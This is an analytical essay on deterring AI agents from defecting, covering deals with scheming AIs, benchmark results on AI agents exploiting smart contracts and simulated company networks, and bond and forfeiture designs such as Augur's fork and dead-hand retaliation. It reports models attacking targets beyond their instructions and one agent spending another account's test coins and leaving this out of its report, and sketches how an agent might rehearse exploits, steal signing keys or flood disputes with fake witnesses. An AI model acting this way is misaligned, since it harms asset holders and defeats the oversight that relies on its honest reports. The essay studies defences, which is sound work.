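Developers control what an AI sees and remembers. They could offer it a fake deal, record its confession, erase its memory of the conversation and give it nothing in return. Redwood Research notes that negotiation is riskier for the AI than for the humans, because the humans keep whatever they learn, while the AI forgets by default.

Deceptive offers can also be cheaper than honest ones. If a real payment costs $1 million and convincing fake evidence of it costs $10,000, a dishonest developer would produce the fake. An AI that thought half of all developers were dishonest before it saw the evidence would have no reason to change its mind afterward, because honest and dishonest developers would show it the same thing. But a $1,000 payment would be cheaper to make than to fake. Small, immediate payments are therefore easier to believe than large promises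 about the distant future.

Staged opportunities to defect make this problem worse because they give the agent reason to suspect that an offer of payment is another test. Redwood Research similarly warns that training AIs on invented facts could damage human credibility. It recommends building a record of kept promises, starting with deals where developers can check the AI's improved behavior and pay at once.

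The problem may ease as AIs become more dangerous, because an AI that does advanced research inside a company needs mostly accurate beliefs about computing and the world. It may also know which kinds of evidence its developers could fake. If developers can fool an AI completely, they can probably also control it without paying it. However, the understanding that helps an AI recognize an honest offer would also help it plan an attack.

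Even if the AI believes the offer, it may doubt that it can keep the money. It cannot own a bank account, and a later government or a new owner of the company could take back whatever the trustees held for it. A company also lacks the authority to promise a share of humanity's future. It can offer its own money or computing time, or promise to store the AI's data, but an AI with larger ambitions may want more.

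### Why humans might not gain from the deal

The period in which deals with an AI are useful may be short. If safeguards work well enough, developers can get most of the help they want from a weak AI without offering it anything in return. If the next model is much more capable, it may be too strong for any deal to keep it cooperating. A deal is worthwhile only with an AI between these two levels of capability, and fast progress could leave little time to negotiate with one.

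Some AIs might have goals so harmful that humans would not want to give them any resources. Others might want only a small favor, such as a high score on their last task. Developers could easily grant such favors to every AI, and might feel obliged to if they thought AIs could be harmed. But an AI that will get what it wants anyway has no reason to offer anything in return.

An AI may also break its promise unintentionally. The same model can behave differently in different conversations, so an agreement with one copy may have no effect on other copies. Redwood Research suggests including a summary of the deal in later prompts or training the model on documents about it, but says it is unclear how well this would work. A model might also claim to be a schemer because it has read that schemers get paid, so Redwood Research would pay only if the AI was really scheming and able to help.

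The value of a deal therefore depends on what humans can check. Developers can test a security hole as soon as an AI reports it. They may need years to find out whether its safety research was honest, and a promise not to take over remains uncertain as long as the AI can break it. For that promise, humans have to rely on keeping q low or on future payments that the AI believes it will lose if it attacks.

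## How well AI agents can attack the software that holds collateral

An agent only has to defeat whatever collects its bond, so q depends on the enforcer. It could be 0.9 against a small escrow program and close to zero against a government. An agent can defeat a smart contract that holds its bond without disrupting the police, the courts or the rest of the economy.

A dishonest agent could also find out whether an attack works before risking its bond. A smart contract gives the same result whenever it starts from the same state and receives the same instructions, so the agent could copy the blockchain to a private machine and attack the copy. Researchers can use the same method to test AI agents, which makes the agents' ability to attack smart contracts unusually easy to measure.

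In the earlier example, a bond of 90 deters an agent with a 50% chance of success. If the chance is 50% because half of all escrow programs have a flaw the agent can exploit, the agent can learn whether its own escrow has one by rehearsing the attack on a copy. It is then like the minister who always knows when a betrayal would succeed. When the attack works on the copy, q is close to 1 and a bond of 90 no longer deters the agent. The bond therefore fails half the time, even though it is large enough according to the formula.

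### Attacks on smart contracts

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with the AI company Anthropic, published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten AI models had eight attempts at each contract, with an hour per attempt. Together they broke into 207 contracts (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulation. Some of the real attacks were public before the models' training data ended, so the models may have remembered them, which makes the figures for later attacks more useful.

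EVMbench, which OpenAI built with the investment firm Paradigm, instead uses 117 flaws that human auditors found in 40 audits, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026). Only 24 of its tasks at launch were attack tasks, according to Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*. The smart contract auditing firm OpenZeppelin (2026) objected that at least four of the flaws rated "high severity" cannot be exploited in practice.

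Three later tests again used real thefts. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) used 22 thefts that happened after the release of every model it tested. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated SCONE-bench with 12 thefts from 2026. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 541 thefts and used 200 of them to test attacks.

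| Test | Targets | Best result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, later thefts | 20 contracts with a known flaw | 13 exploited, for $3.7 million |
| Xiao and colleagues, new contracts | 2,849 contracts with no known flaw | 2 exploited, for $3,694 |
| OpenAI | Flaws from audits | 71% exploited |
| Peng and colleagues | 22 contracts with a known flaw | None exploited in 110 attempts |
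| Cheng and colleagues | 12 contracts with a known flaw | All 12 exploited, for $35 million |
| Huang and colleagues | 200 contracts with a known flaw | $57.4 million, and on average 44% of the real attacker's profit |

Most of these tests measure how often an agent succeeds when a flaw exists. An agent trying to take back its bond also needs the escrow holding it to have a flaw. The agents found a usable flaw in two of the 2,849 new contracts. Those contracts were tokens that people were already trading, and escrow programs may be more or less secure. Newer models would probably find more flaws.

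The cost of attempting an attack is too low to protect the collateral. Running GPT-5 on all the new contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, which left a profit of only $109 per successful attack. But a bonded agent would avoid most of that cost because it has only one contract to examine. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the agent that took the most money cost $2.39 per case.

### Why the results range from none to all

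Thirteen successes in 20 and none in 110 are hard to reconcile, since both tests used models of the same generation. The most likely explanation is that Xiao and colleagues gave their agents more help. Each agent received the contract's source code, details of its balances and a million coins, which would be worth billions of dollars if they were ether. Peng and colleagues' agents had to look up the state of the blockchain and obtain the tokens they needed for the attack. The best of these agents detected 65% of the flaws, but none turned a flaw into a profit.

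For the attack tasks, Huang and colleagues told the agents in advance which function was faulty and what type of fault it had. When the agents had to find this out for themselves, the best score was 37.5%.

Human help also makes a large difference. Peng and colleagues cite an EVMbench experiment in which hints raised an agent's attack score from 65.2% to 95.7%. The money at stake often belongs to the agent's operator, who may therefore be willing to supply hints.

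Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, achieved the perfect score that Cheng and colleagues report, with up to eight tries at each contract. The next best model took about $20 million from the same 12 contracts. The dollar totals are a poor measure of skill. In the earlier test by Xiao and colleagues, two contracts supplied 92% of the money from later thefts. How much an attack yielded depended mainly on how much the contract held, so shared vaults would be especially tempting targets.

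### Attacks on simulated company networks

Even a flawless program may depend on an administrator, a verifier or an oracle. People have bought or manipulated votes and oracles for years. An agent could instead break into the computer network behind them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability on simulated company networks. The first, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended, and taking it over requires 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps in April 2026, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for a later version of the model, which also completed a second network, Cooling Tower.

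AISI added stronger security to its hardest test, Zero Energy, and did not plant a way in. In December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and exclude one run that an infrastructure fault cut short.

| Network | Model | Completed attacks |
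|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

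AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that favored the attacker: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had automated protection but nobody watching it, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. That last advantage matters less for bonds than for a break-in from outside, because an agent that a company has hired to handle its email or accounts is already inside the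 company's network. The risk to the bond then depends on whether the administrator's key is also on that network.

### Live defenders and recovered money

The National Cyber Security Centre advises British organizations on security. Its deputy technology chief warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the Zero Energy test is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

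Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also supports his caution. In the evaluation's shorter tasks, the model succeeded in every simulated network attack, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% on evasion tasks, against 51% for the older model, and failed to break into any fully hardened target. Newer models seem to have become better at breaking into networks but hardly better at avoiding detection, so an enforcer whose staff monitor its systems has an advantage over one without such staff.

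Monitoring helps less when the target is a smart contract, because an attacker can empty it in a single transaction, leaving the defender nothing to interrupt. Many contracts also have no staff. Xiao and colleagues tried to warn the developers of both flawed contracts they had found. The developers of the first never replied, and the researchers found no way to contact those of the second.

The simulations don't measure whether a thief could keep the money. In a real theft, an exchange might refuse the coins, other participants might freeze them or move to a copy of the ledger, and prosecutors might charge whoever ran the agent. An anonymous rescuer secured all the money at risk in the first of the two flawed contracts and returned it to its owners. A real attacker exploited the flaw in the second to take about $1,000, four days after the agents had found it. The prospect of recovery reduces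 the prize W, but two cases are too few to estimate by how much.

### Would a model choose to attack?

In all these tests, people told the model to attack. The evidence is mixed on whether a model that can break into a vault would do so unasked.

In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its instructions more often than earlier OpenAI models did. But in OpenAI's own tests, quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Whether a model stays within its authorized targets apparently depends heavily on the situation, so a good result in one test is weak evidence of how the model will behave in another.

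Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes a model that needed coins on a test network, where they have no value. The model spent some from someone else's account after reasoning that the owner had in effect abandoned them, and it left this out of its final report. It might have behaved differently with real money. OpenAI discovered what had happened three months later. By then, a provider could have withdrawn its reserve under the insurance design of Hua and colleagues, which allows withdrawal after thirty days.

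None of these models had posted a bond or expected to lose anything by misbehaving, so the results provide little evidence about whether an AI model would weigh q against a possible forfeiture, as the threshold model assumes.

### Finding the flaws first

Owners can use the same agents as thieves to find flaws in their code. Of the 22 thefts that Peng and colleagues studied, six exploited flaws that all or nearly all of the agents detected. The owners could probably have caught those flaws by scanning the code for a few dollars before putting money in it. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models, and OpenAI has committed $10 million in credits to defensive work.

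Owners still have to fix the flaws they find, and agents are worse at fixing flaws than at finding them. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the best agents repaired fewer than a quarter of the flawed contracts without breaking something. About 72% of the 541 contracts could not be repaired because nobody can change their code once they are on the blockchain. An owner who finds a flaw in one of these has to move the money out, if the contract allows it.

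Designers of bonds must therefore decide whether to let an administrator replace the code. This would let the owner repair flaws, but an attacker could then target the administrator's key. If nobody can replace the code, that risk disappears, but any undiscovered flaw is permanent.

Permanent code also has to withstand models that don't exist yet. A scan with today's best model removes the flaws that today's attackers would find most easily, but models are improving quickly. GPT-5 scored 33.3% on EVMbench, and GPT-5.3-Codex, released just over six months later, scored 71.0%. A bond that stays locked up for two years may face several such improvements, so q can rise even if the agent only waits for an upgrade. Shorter lock-ups, with a fresh scan before each renewal, would limit this rise.

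### Which enforcers could an agent disable today?

The results suggest very different answers for different enforcers.

| Enforcer | What the agent would have to do | Could a leading model do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Small escrow program that nobody has audited | Exploit a flaw in public code | Plausibly, if there is a flaw |
| Program with a replaceable administrator, verifier or oracle | Take over the computer that controls it | Plausibly, if nobody is watching the network |
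| Widely used program that many experts have checked | Find a flaw they all missed | Occasionally |
| Large blockchain | Control at least a third of the stake, or break the software most validators run | These tests give no sign of it |
| State | Stop its courts and police from acting, now and later | No |

The third row is the least certain. OpenAI notes that heavily used contracts receive more scrutiny than those in EVMbench and may be harder to exploit. Yet in November 2025, an attacker stole more than $120 million from Balancer, a large, well-known exchange. OpenAI classifies GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities as "Critical" and reports in the model's documentation that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step.

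A government department can still collect a debt after a cyberattack, but an escrow program that has lost its money has no other way to collect. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British department. Engadget reports that one such attack took some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline for days. After an attack like that, a department has backups of its records, its officials can work by telephone, and a court can order payment the following year.

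Ordinary customers cannot yet use the models as AISI tested them, because the public versions have safeguards against this kind of work. That protection depends on the developer running the model, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose learned parameters are public, can remove its safeguards. AISI thinks open-weight models may reach comparable cyber abilities in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. If they do, a two-year bond posted now would still be locked up at that point.

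## Forfeiture that still happens when the enforcer is disabled

Whoever sets up a bond can arrange in advance for the agent to lose it even if the agent disables the enforcer, which changes how large the bond has to be.

### The required bond

Let s, the survival of forfeiture, be the chance that the agent loses its bond even though its attack has disabled the enforcer. A successful attacker then keeps the bond only with probability 1 − s, so attacking is worth q(W + (1 − s)B) on average. Cooperation is still worth V + B, so it is the better choice if

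B ≥ (qW − V) / (1 − q(1 − s)).

The table gives the required bond for the earlier prize of 100 and continuation value of 5.

| Chance of disabling the enforcer (q) | s = 0 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 82 | 60 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 850 | 447 | 155 | 85 |
| 0.99 | 9,400 | 862 | 186 | 94 |
| 1 | No bond is enough | 950 | 190 | 95 |

Even an unreliable arrangement for forfeiture greatly reduces the required bond when q is high. At q = 0.9, a one-in-ten chance that forfeiture survives almost halves the bond, and an even chance cuts it from 850 to 155. Making forfeiture certain reduces it by only another 70. Mistakes about q also matter less when forfeiture is more likely to survive. Suppose an enforcer believes q is 0.9 but it is really 0.95. When s is 0, the enforcer sets a bond of 850 but needs 1,800. When s is 0.5, the enforcer sets 155 and needs 171.

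The agent's wealth still limits deterrence, because a bond of 85 is still close to the whole prize. A bond of 90 deters its owner up to q = 0.5 if s is 0, and up to q = 0.95 if s is 1. A bond of 10 deters its owner up to q = 0.14 if s is 0, and up to q = 0.15 if s is 1, so raising s from 0 to 1 makes a poor agent only slightly easier to deter. At s = 1, a unit of bond deters exactly as much as a unit of future pay that the agent loses if the payer is disabled.

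The bond must also be something that the agent would miss and could not replace after winning. If the bond is in a currency whose ledger the agent has taken over, the agent can credit itself with new coins to replace the ones it lost. It then ends up with W + B despite the forfeiture, and the required bond is 850 again.

### Bonds that need a release

With a release-dependent bond, a program destroys the money at a deadline unless a working authority confirms that the agent has behaved well. An agent that disables the authority therefore loses its bond, whereas in ordinary escrow it would get the money back unless somebody acted against it. In the insurance design of Hua and colleagues, the provider benefits when the verifier does not respond, because the disputed money can return to the provider's reserve. A release-dependent version would destroy that money or pay it to the user.

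Augur, a platform for betting on real-world events, has a small bond that works in a similar way. According to *Augur* (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2015), anyone who opens a market must name a person to report the result and post a "no-show bond". If that person does not report within three days, the market's creator forfeits the bond to the first member of the public who reports correctly, and nobody has to establish why the named person did not report.

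An attacker can defeat a release-dependent bond by capturing the authority instead of silencing it. For example, an agent that steals the authority's signing key can approve its own release. If 60% of successful attacks silence the authority and 40% capture it, s is 0.6 and the required bond at q = 0.9 is 133.

### Custody out of the agent's reach

Another approach is to leave the bond with somebody the agent cannot easily attack, such as a bank in another country. Staking bitcoin to protect a different blockchain works the same way.

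One well-established version is the demand guarantee, which banks commonly issue for construction and export contracts. The bank promises to pay the client a fixed sum if the client presents a written demand in the agreed form before a set date. It checks the documents but not whether the contractor broke the contract. It then recovers the money from the contractor, often from a deposit. A contractor that has bribed the judge in the underlying dispute therefore gains little, although courts in many countries will block a plainly fraudulent demand.

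Suppose a guarantee for 85 expires on 30 June and the agent attacks its client's computers on 1 June. If the client sends the bank a paper demand on 10 June, the agent still loses 85. If the attack leaves the client unable to make any demand until July, the guarantee expires and the agent loses nothing. A demand guarantee therefore protects the client better when the agent has captured the court than when the agent has prevented the client from making a demand. The client can reduce this risk by authorizing a second party to make the demand, or by using a guarantee that renews automatically until the client agrees in writing to end it.

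An agent inside the client's network could also forge that agreement. The custodian therefore needs to confirm any release through a channel outside that network, and to have a waiting period longer than a break-in is likely to stay hidden.

Assets held in a distant country can stay out of a victor's reach even when their owner is completely defeated. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, about $7 billion of the Afghan central bank's reserves were in the United States, which froze them. The Taliban had not pledged this money, so the freeze reduced their prize W rather than forfeiting a bond. The reserves also did not deter the takeover, so the case shows only that distant custody can withstand one.

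### Several independent enforcers

A client can also give several parties the power to make it lose the bond. For example, it could sign an instruction in advance that would destroy the bond, then leave copies with five firms in different countries, any of which could send it.

Extra enforcers are least effective against the most dangerous agents, which are the most likely to disable each one. If an attack disables each of five enforcers with probability 0.5, independently of the others, it disables all five only 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If the probability is 0.9, it disables all five 59% of the time.

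These figures also depend heavily on the five firms failing independently. The firms might run the same software, rent computers from the same provider or learn of breaches from the same log. Suppose a shared flaw disables all five 20% of the time, and each firm is still disabled half the time overall. All five are then disabled at once about 21% of the time instead of 3%, and adding more enforcers cannot bring this below 20%.

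The next table shows how this changes the required bond at q = 0.9. It assumes that the agent wins the prize by disabling one particular enforcer but keeps its bond only if it disables all of them. In the last column, the agent still disables each enforcer 90% of the time, but a shared flaw lets it disable all of them together 80% of the time.

| Number of enforcers | Required bond if they fail independently | Required bond with a shared flaw |
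|---|---|---|
| 1 | 850 | 850 |
| 2 | 447 | 567 |
| 5 | 208 | 439 |
| 10 | 131 | 425 |

If the enforcers share a flaw, going from five to ten saves only 14. Replacing the software at one of the five firms would probably do more good than hiring five more that run the same program.

If any one enforcer can take the bond, a single enforcer's mistake is enough to forfeit it. Requiring several to agree prevents most mistakes, but it also lets the agent block forfeiture by disabling fewer enforcers. The table is for five independent enforcers, each with a 2% chance of wrongly deciding to take an honest agent's bond.

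| Enforcers needed to take the bond | Forfeiture fails, if each falls 50% of the time | Forfeiture fails, if each falls 90% of the time | Honest agent loses its bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 3% | 59% | 9.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 19% | 92% | 0.4% |
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 99% | 0.008% |

Against a strong agent, a majority rule is worse than a single enforcer. Forfeiture fails 99% of the time when three of five enforcers must agree, compared with 90% for a single enforcer. Committees usually decide by majority to avoid wrongful punishment, but that rule is poorly suited to surviving an attack.

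Enforcers can also interfere with one another. In EigenLayer, a system that lets the same ether back several services, both a service and the Ethereum blockchain can slash the same stake. The security firm Sigma Prime gives an example in which a service slashes half of 32 ether and Ethereum then slashes 16. The owner keeps 8 ether instead of losing all 32, because the two penalties overlap by 8. A bond that several enforcers rely on may therefore be too small for all of them.

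### Augur's fork

Anyone on a list of enforcers is a possible target, but a fork relies on outsiders who are on no such list. It splits a token into rival versions and lets the public decide which version is worth anything. An early proposal, *Get the facts, hard-fork all the things*, described a short program that would keep a separate balance for each holder in every "possible world". People who disagreed about a fact could then trade in different worlds.

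Augur uses a fork as its last resort. Its token, REP, gives holders the right to report the results of bets and earn fees for doing so. Anyone who thinks a reported result is false can stake REP on another one. The stake needed to overturn the current result is

2A − 3S,

where A is everything staked on the market so far and S is the part already staked on the challenger's result. If the first reporter stakes 1 on "no", a challenger needs 2 to change the result to "yes". Changing it back takes 3, and the next two reversals take 6 and 12. These amounts give successful challengers a 50% profit. If "yes" wins after the challenge of 6, its supporters have staked 8 in all and share the 4 staked on "no".

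A successful challenge backed by at least 2.5% of all REP triggers a fork. Augur then creates a separate "universe" for each possible result, and holders have up to 60 days to move their tokens into one of them. The bet is settled according to the universe that receives the most tokens. Holders can't move tokens back, and REP already staked on a result can go only to that result's universe.

Peterson and colleagues expect nobody to bet in a universe whose reporters have lied. REP tokens there would earn no fees and should be worth nothing, even if that universe won. A liar with enough REP to win the vote can therefore still lose its bond through the fall in price, without a judge to enforce the forfeiture.

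The cost of an attack is

(P − P_f) × S × M,

where P is the price of REP before the fork, P_f is its price in the false universe, M is the total supply and S is now the share of tokens that honest holders move to the true universe. Suppose there are 8 million tokens at $1 each and honest holders move 20% of them. The attacker has to move just over 1.6 million, and loses about $1.6 million if they become worthless. If the false tokens keep half their value, the attacker loses only $800,000. If honest holders move more than half of all tokens, the attack can't succeed at any price.

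The attacker could gain all the money in unsettled bets, including bets on other platforms that copy Augur's results. Peterson and colleagues assume that those platforms hold at most half as much as Augur, that at least 20% of REP moves to the true universe and that false tokens are worthless. On those assumptions, all REP must be worth at least 7.5 times the money in Augur's own bets (1.5/0.2). The wealth limit applies here too, because the collateral has to grow with the attacker's possible gain.

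### The 2026 test

For years nobody triggered a fork, because doing so loses money. Omelchenko's *REP Jumps 50% in a Week as Dev Gets Community Support* describes how Micah Zoltu, an Augur developer, raised 200,000 REP to force one. The contributors knew they would lose their tokens. Zoltu wanted to see the mechanism work and to reduce the holders to people who were "actually paying attention".

The fork took place in 2026 over a bet about NASA's Artemis II mission to the Moon. CoinGecko, which tracks token prices, dates the end of the migration to 3 August and lists 6.55 million successor tokens in circulation.

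It is hard to say how many holders lost out. If 200,000 REP was 2.5% of the supply, there were 8 million tokens before the fork. But Williams (2026), in *Augur (REP) Trading 7.5% Lower Over Last 7 Days*, gives a June price of $0.88 and a total value of $9.72 million, which implies about 11 million. The successor supply is therefore between 59% and 82% of the old one. Some of the missing tokens may have belonged to people who had not lied about anything but had lost their passwords years before or missed the deadline.

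Augur's fork shows that the software can split the token and that many holders will follow, but it did not test how they would respond to an attacker with millions at stake. Zoltu told Omelchenko that he had chosen a time when Augur had no active markets, so a successful liar would have had nothing to steal. The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question*, a syndicated article, therefore claims too much when it presents the fork as a test under "real economic conditions".

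At the June price, 200,000 REP cost only about $176,000. Anyone willing to lose that much could have forced every other holder to move their tokens or risk the tokens losing their value. Under the 7.5 rule, REP worth $9.72 million could protect only about $1.3 million in bets.

Augur's developers have proposed a successor called Lituus. According to The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi*, Lituus would restore the token supply after a fork by auctioning new tokens, so an attacker would have to buy a dominant share twice.

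### EigenLayer's forkable token

Augur's fork protects one platform. Eigen Labs, the company behind EigenLayer, designed a token called EIGEN to do the same for many kinds of service. Its starting point is that a program on a blockchain can prove some offences but not others:

- A program can prove that a validator signed two conflicting blocks.
- A program cannot know that a bitcoin costs more than $1, but any reasonable observer can see that an oracle reporting that price is wrong.
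- If the people guarding a secret leak it, the victim may be the only one who knows.

The EIGEN token is for punishing offences that observers can agree on. Any challenger can create a copy of the token in which the accused stakers own nothing. If users accept the accusation, they value the copy and abandon the original, so the offenders' coins become worthless. Hive did something similar to Sun's stake when it split from Steem. A majority vote of the stakers would not work, because a dishonest majority could slash the honest minority. A fixed committee could do the same if an attacker captured it.

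The challenger has to post a bond larger than the cost a false alarm would impose on everyone who has to examine it. A fork also makes sense only if there is enough dishonest stake to destroy. No community would split its currency to collect a bond of 155 from one agent, so a fork can protect a bonding system against capture but cannot settle everyday cases.

Eigen Labs would also use the slashed stake to compensate the victims, as Deb and colleagues proposed for Ethereum. If a service has at least as much stake behind it as its users could lose, they can be fully compensated even if the attacker profits elsewhere, for example by betting on a fall in the token's price, and so may not be deterred.

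A forkable token is awkward in ordinary finance, since a lending program that holds it as collateral might end up with the worthless version. EIGEN therefore comes in two forms. Stakers use the form that can fork, while borrowers and traders can use a form that forks don't affect and exchange it later for tokens on whichever fork they choose.

A fork fails if the public cannot agree. The EIGEN whitepaper by Eigen Labs calls this "intersubjective collapse" and recommends settling the rules so precisely in advance that each user can apply them alone. Some offences, such as refusing to publish data, leave evidence only for people watching at the time. An AI agent that flooded the discussion with fake witnesses might need to convince only half the users. Both versions of the token might then keep some value, and so would the agent's bond.

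A fork also doesn't help if the bond is in dollars or bitcoin, because the people who determine what those currencies are worth have no reason to follow a dispute about one agent. For a fork to work, the bond has to be in a token whose value depends on people who care about the verdict.

CoinDesk's *The Protocol* (2024) reported that EIGEN's forking mechanism was unfinished when Eigen Labs announced the token. In a later whitepaper, Eigen Labs still relies on EIGEN's ability to fork to secure a cloud service that would run AI agents. The case for EIGEN therefore rests mainly on its design, whereas Augur has at least carried out a fork.

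### Automatic retaliation

Nuclear planners have faced an extreme form of the same problem. If a first strike would kill everyone who can order retaliation, the threat deters nobody unless someone or something else can carry it out. The attacker has not deposited anything, but the threat works like a bond whose size is everything the retaliation would destroy. The size of the bond is therefore not limited by what the agent is able to deposit.

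Britain prepares for the loss of its government with letters of last resort. Each new prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of Britain's four nuclear-missile submarines. The letters stay locked in a safe on board, and a commander opens one only if an attack appears to have wiped out the government. The prime minister can reportedly order the commander to retaliate, hold fire, join an ally's forces or use their own judgment. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

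Suppose a strike has a 90% chance of killing the leadership, the prize is worth 100, peace is worth 5 to the attacker and retaliation would cost it 200. By the formula, retaliation has to survive the strike at least 36% of the time. If the attacker believes there is a 90% chance that a submarine survives and a 50% chance that its letter orders retaliation, s is 0.45, enough to deter the attack. A prime minister who has ordered the commanders to hold fire deters the attacker just as well, as long as the order stays secret.

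The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, and first tested it in 1984. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* describes how it worked:

1. Officials switched it on in a crisis.
2. It watched for nuclear explosions with seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors.
3. If it detected an attack, it tried to contact political and military leaders.
4. If it could not reach them, it treated retaliation as necessary.

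ABC News reports that the system was not fully automatic. But according to Gizmodo, once the system gave the order, it could launch missiles without the local crews.

The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, which is puzzling if its purpose was to frighten the Americans. Gizmodo suggests it may have served mainly to restrain the Soviet leaders. If they knew retaliation would follow even if they died, they could wait to see whether an alarm was real instead of launching at once. An enforcer that can still punish after its own defeat has less reason to strike first, so a higher s may reduce the danger of a preventive attack as well as the size of the required bond.

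Perimeter's separate conditions also made an accidental launch less likely. If the sensors had a 1% chance of a false alarm during a crisis, and the lines to the leaders independently had a 1% chance of failing, both would happen in one crisis out of 10,000 on average. But a single event can cause both. An earthquake might shake the seismic sensors and cut the telephone lines, which is a good reason to measure radiation as well.

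No country has destroyed the leadership of a nuclear power, so nobody knows whether either arrangement would work. The absence of an attack is also weak evidence that they deter one, because most countries had many other reasons not to start a nuclear war.

A client that hires an AI agent could use a much milder version by leaving the agent's logs with a lawyer, who would send them to the police and to the bank holding the bond unless the client cancelled the instruction each week. This would help with the first two steps of collection, noticing and judging the breach, if the client could no longer do either. The lawyer could also phone the client before sending anything, which is the same precaution as Perimeter's attempt to reach the leaders.

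### What false triggers cost

Any arrangement that takes a bond without the usual enforcer may also take it from an honest agent. Let f be the chance of this. Cooperation is then worth V + (1 − f)B, and the required bond becomes

B ≥ (qW − V) / (1 − f − q(1 − s)).

An honest agent also has to be willing to post the bond. Its expected loss is fB, so it will refuse the job if that is more than V. With a bond of 85 and a V of 5, it refuses if f is above about 6%.

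Accidents could easily exceed that. If an authority has a 1% chance each month of losing its key or going out of business, it has a 21% chance of failing within two years. The honest agent's expected loss on a bond of 85 is then about 18. A failure also removes the deterrent. Once the agent knows it can no longer recover its bond, it has only V to lose, so in this example it would defect at any q above 0.05.

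A grace period gives people time to appoint a replacement before the program destroys the bond, but it also gives an attacker time to steal a key or forge a release.

Whoever controls the release can also demand money from an honest agent by threatening to withhold a signature. The agent has reason to pay up to the whole bond to avoid this, even if the releaser would gain nothing from destroying the bond. An outside attacker can make the same threat to many agents at once. If 100 agents have each posted 85 with one authority, an attacker who takes the authority offline can demand a share of the 8,500 for restoring it.

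Extortion and accidents are both less likely when there are several releasers and any one of them can release the bond. If there are three and each has a 10% chance of failing innocently, all three fail only one time in 1,000. But an agent with a 50% chance of stealing each key has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one. Extra releasers therefore protect an honest agent, but the client gets protection from extra enforcers who can each take the bond independently.

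An agent strong enough to defeat a court may also be strong enough to threaten the person who holds the release key. A time lock helps because nobody gains by threatening someone who cannot yet release the bond. However, the agent has to know about the lock, and it can still return when the lock expires. A releaser who can destroy the key at the first sign of trouble is harder to coerce, but a nervous one might destroy it over a false alarm. The members of Indexed Finance drove off an attacker by threatening to lock away their own assets, but still paid about $10,000 to end the standoff.

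The most reliable forfeiture is therefore not always the best choice. The table compares two arrangements at q = 0.9.

| | Required bond | Honest agent's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeiture survives 90% of the time, with 10% false triggers | 105 | 10.5 |
| Forfeiture survives 50% of the time, with 1% false triggers | 157 | 1.6 |

An honest agent with a continuation value of 5 would refuse the first arrangement unless the client paid it more, but would accept the second if it had 157 to post.
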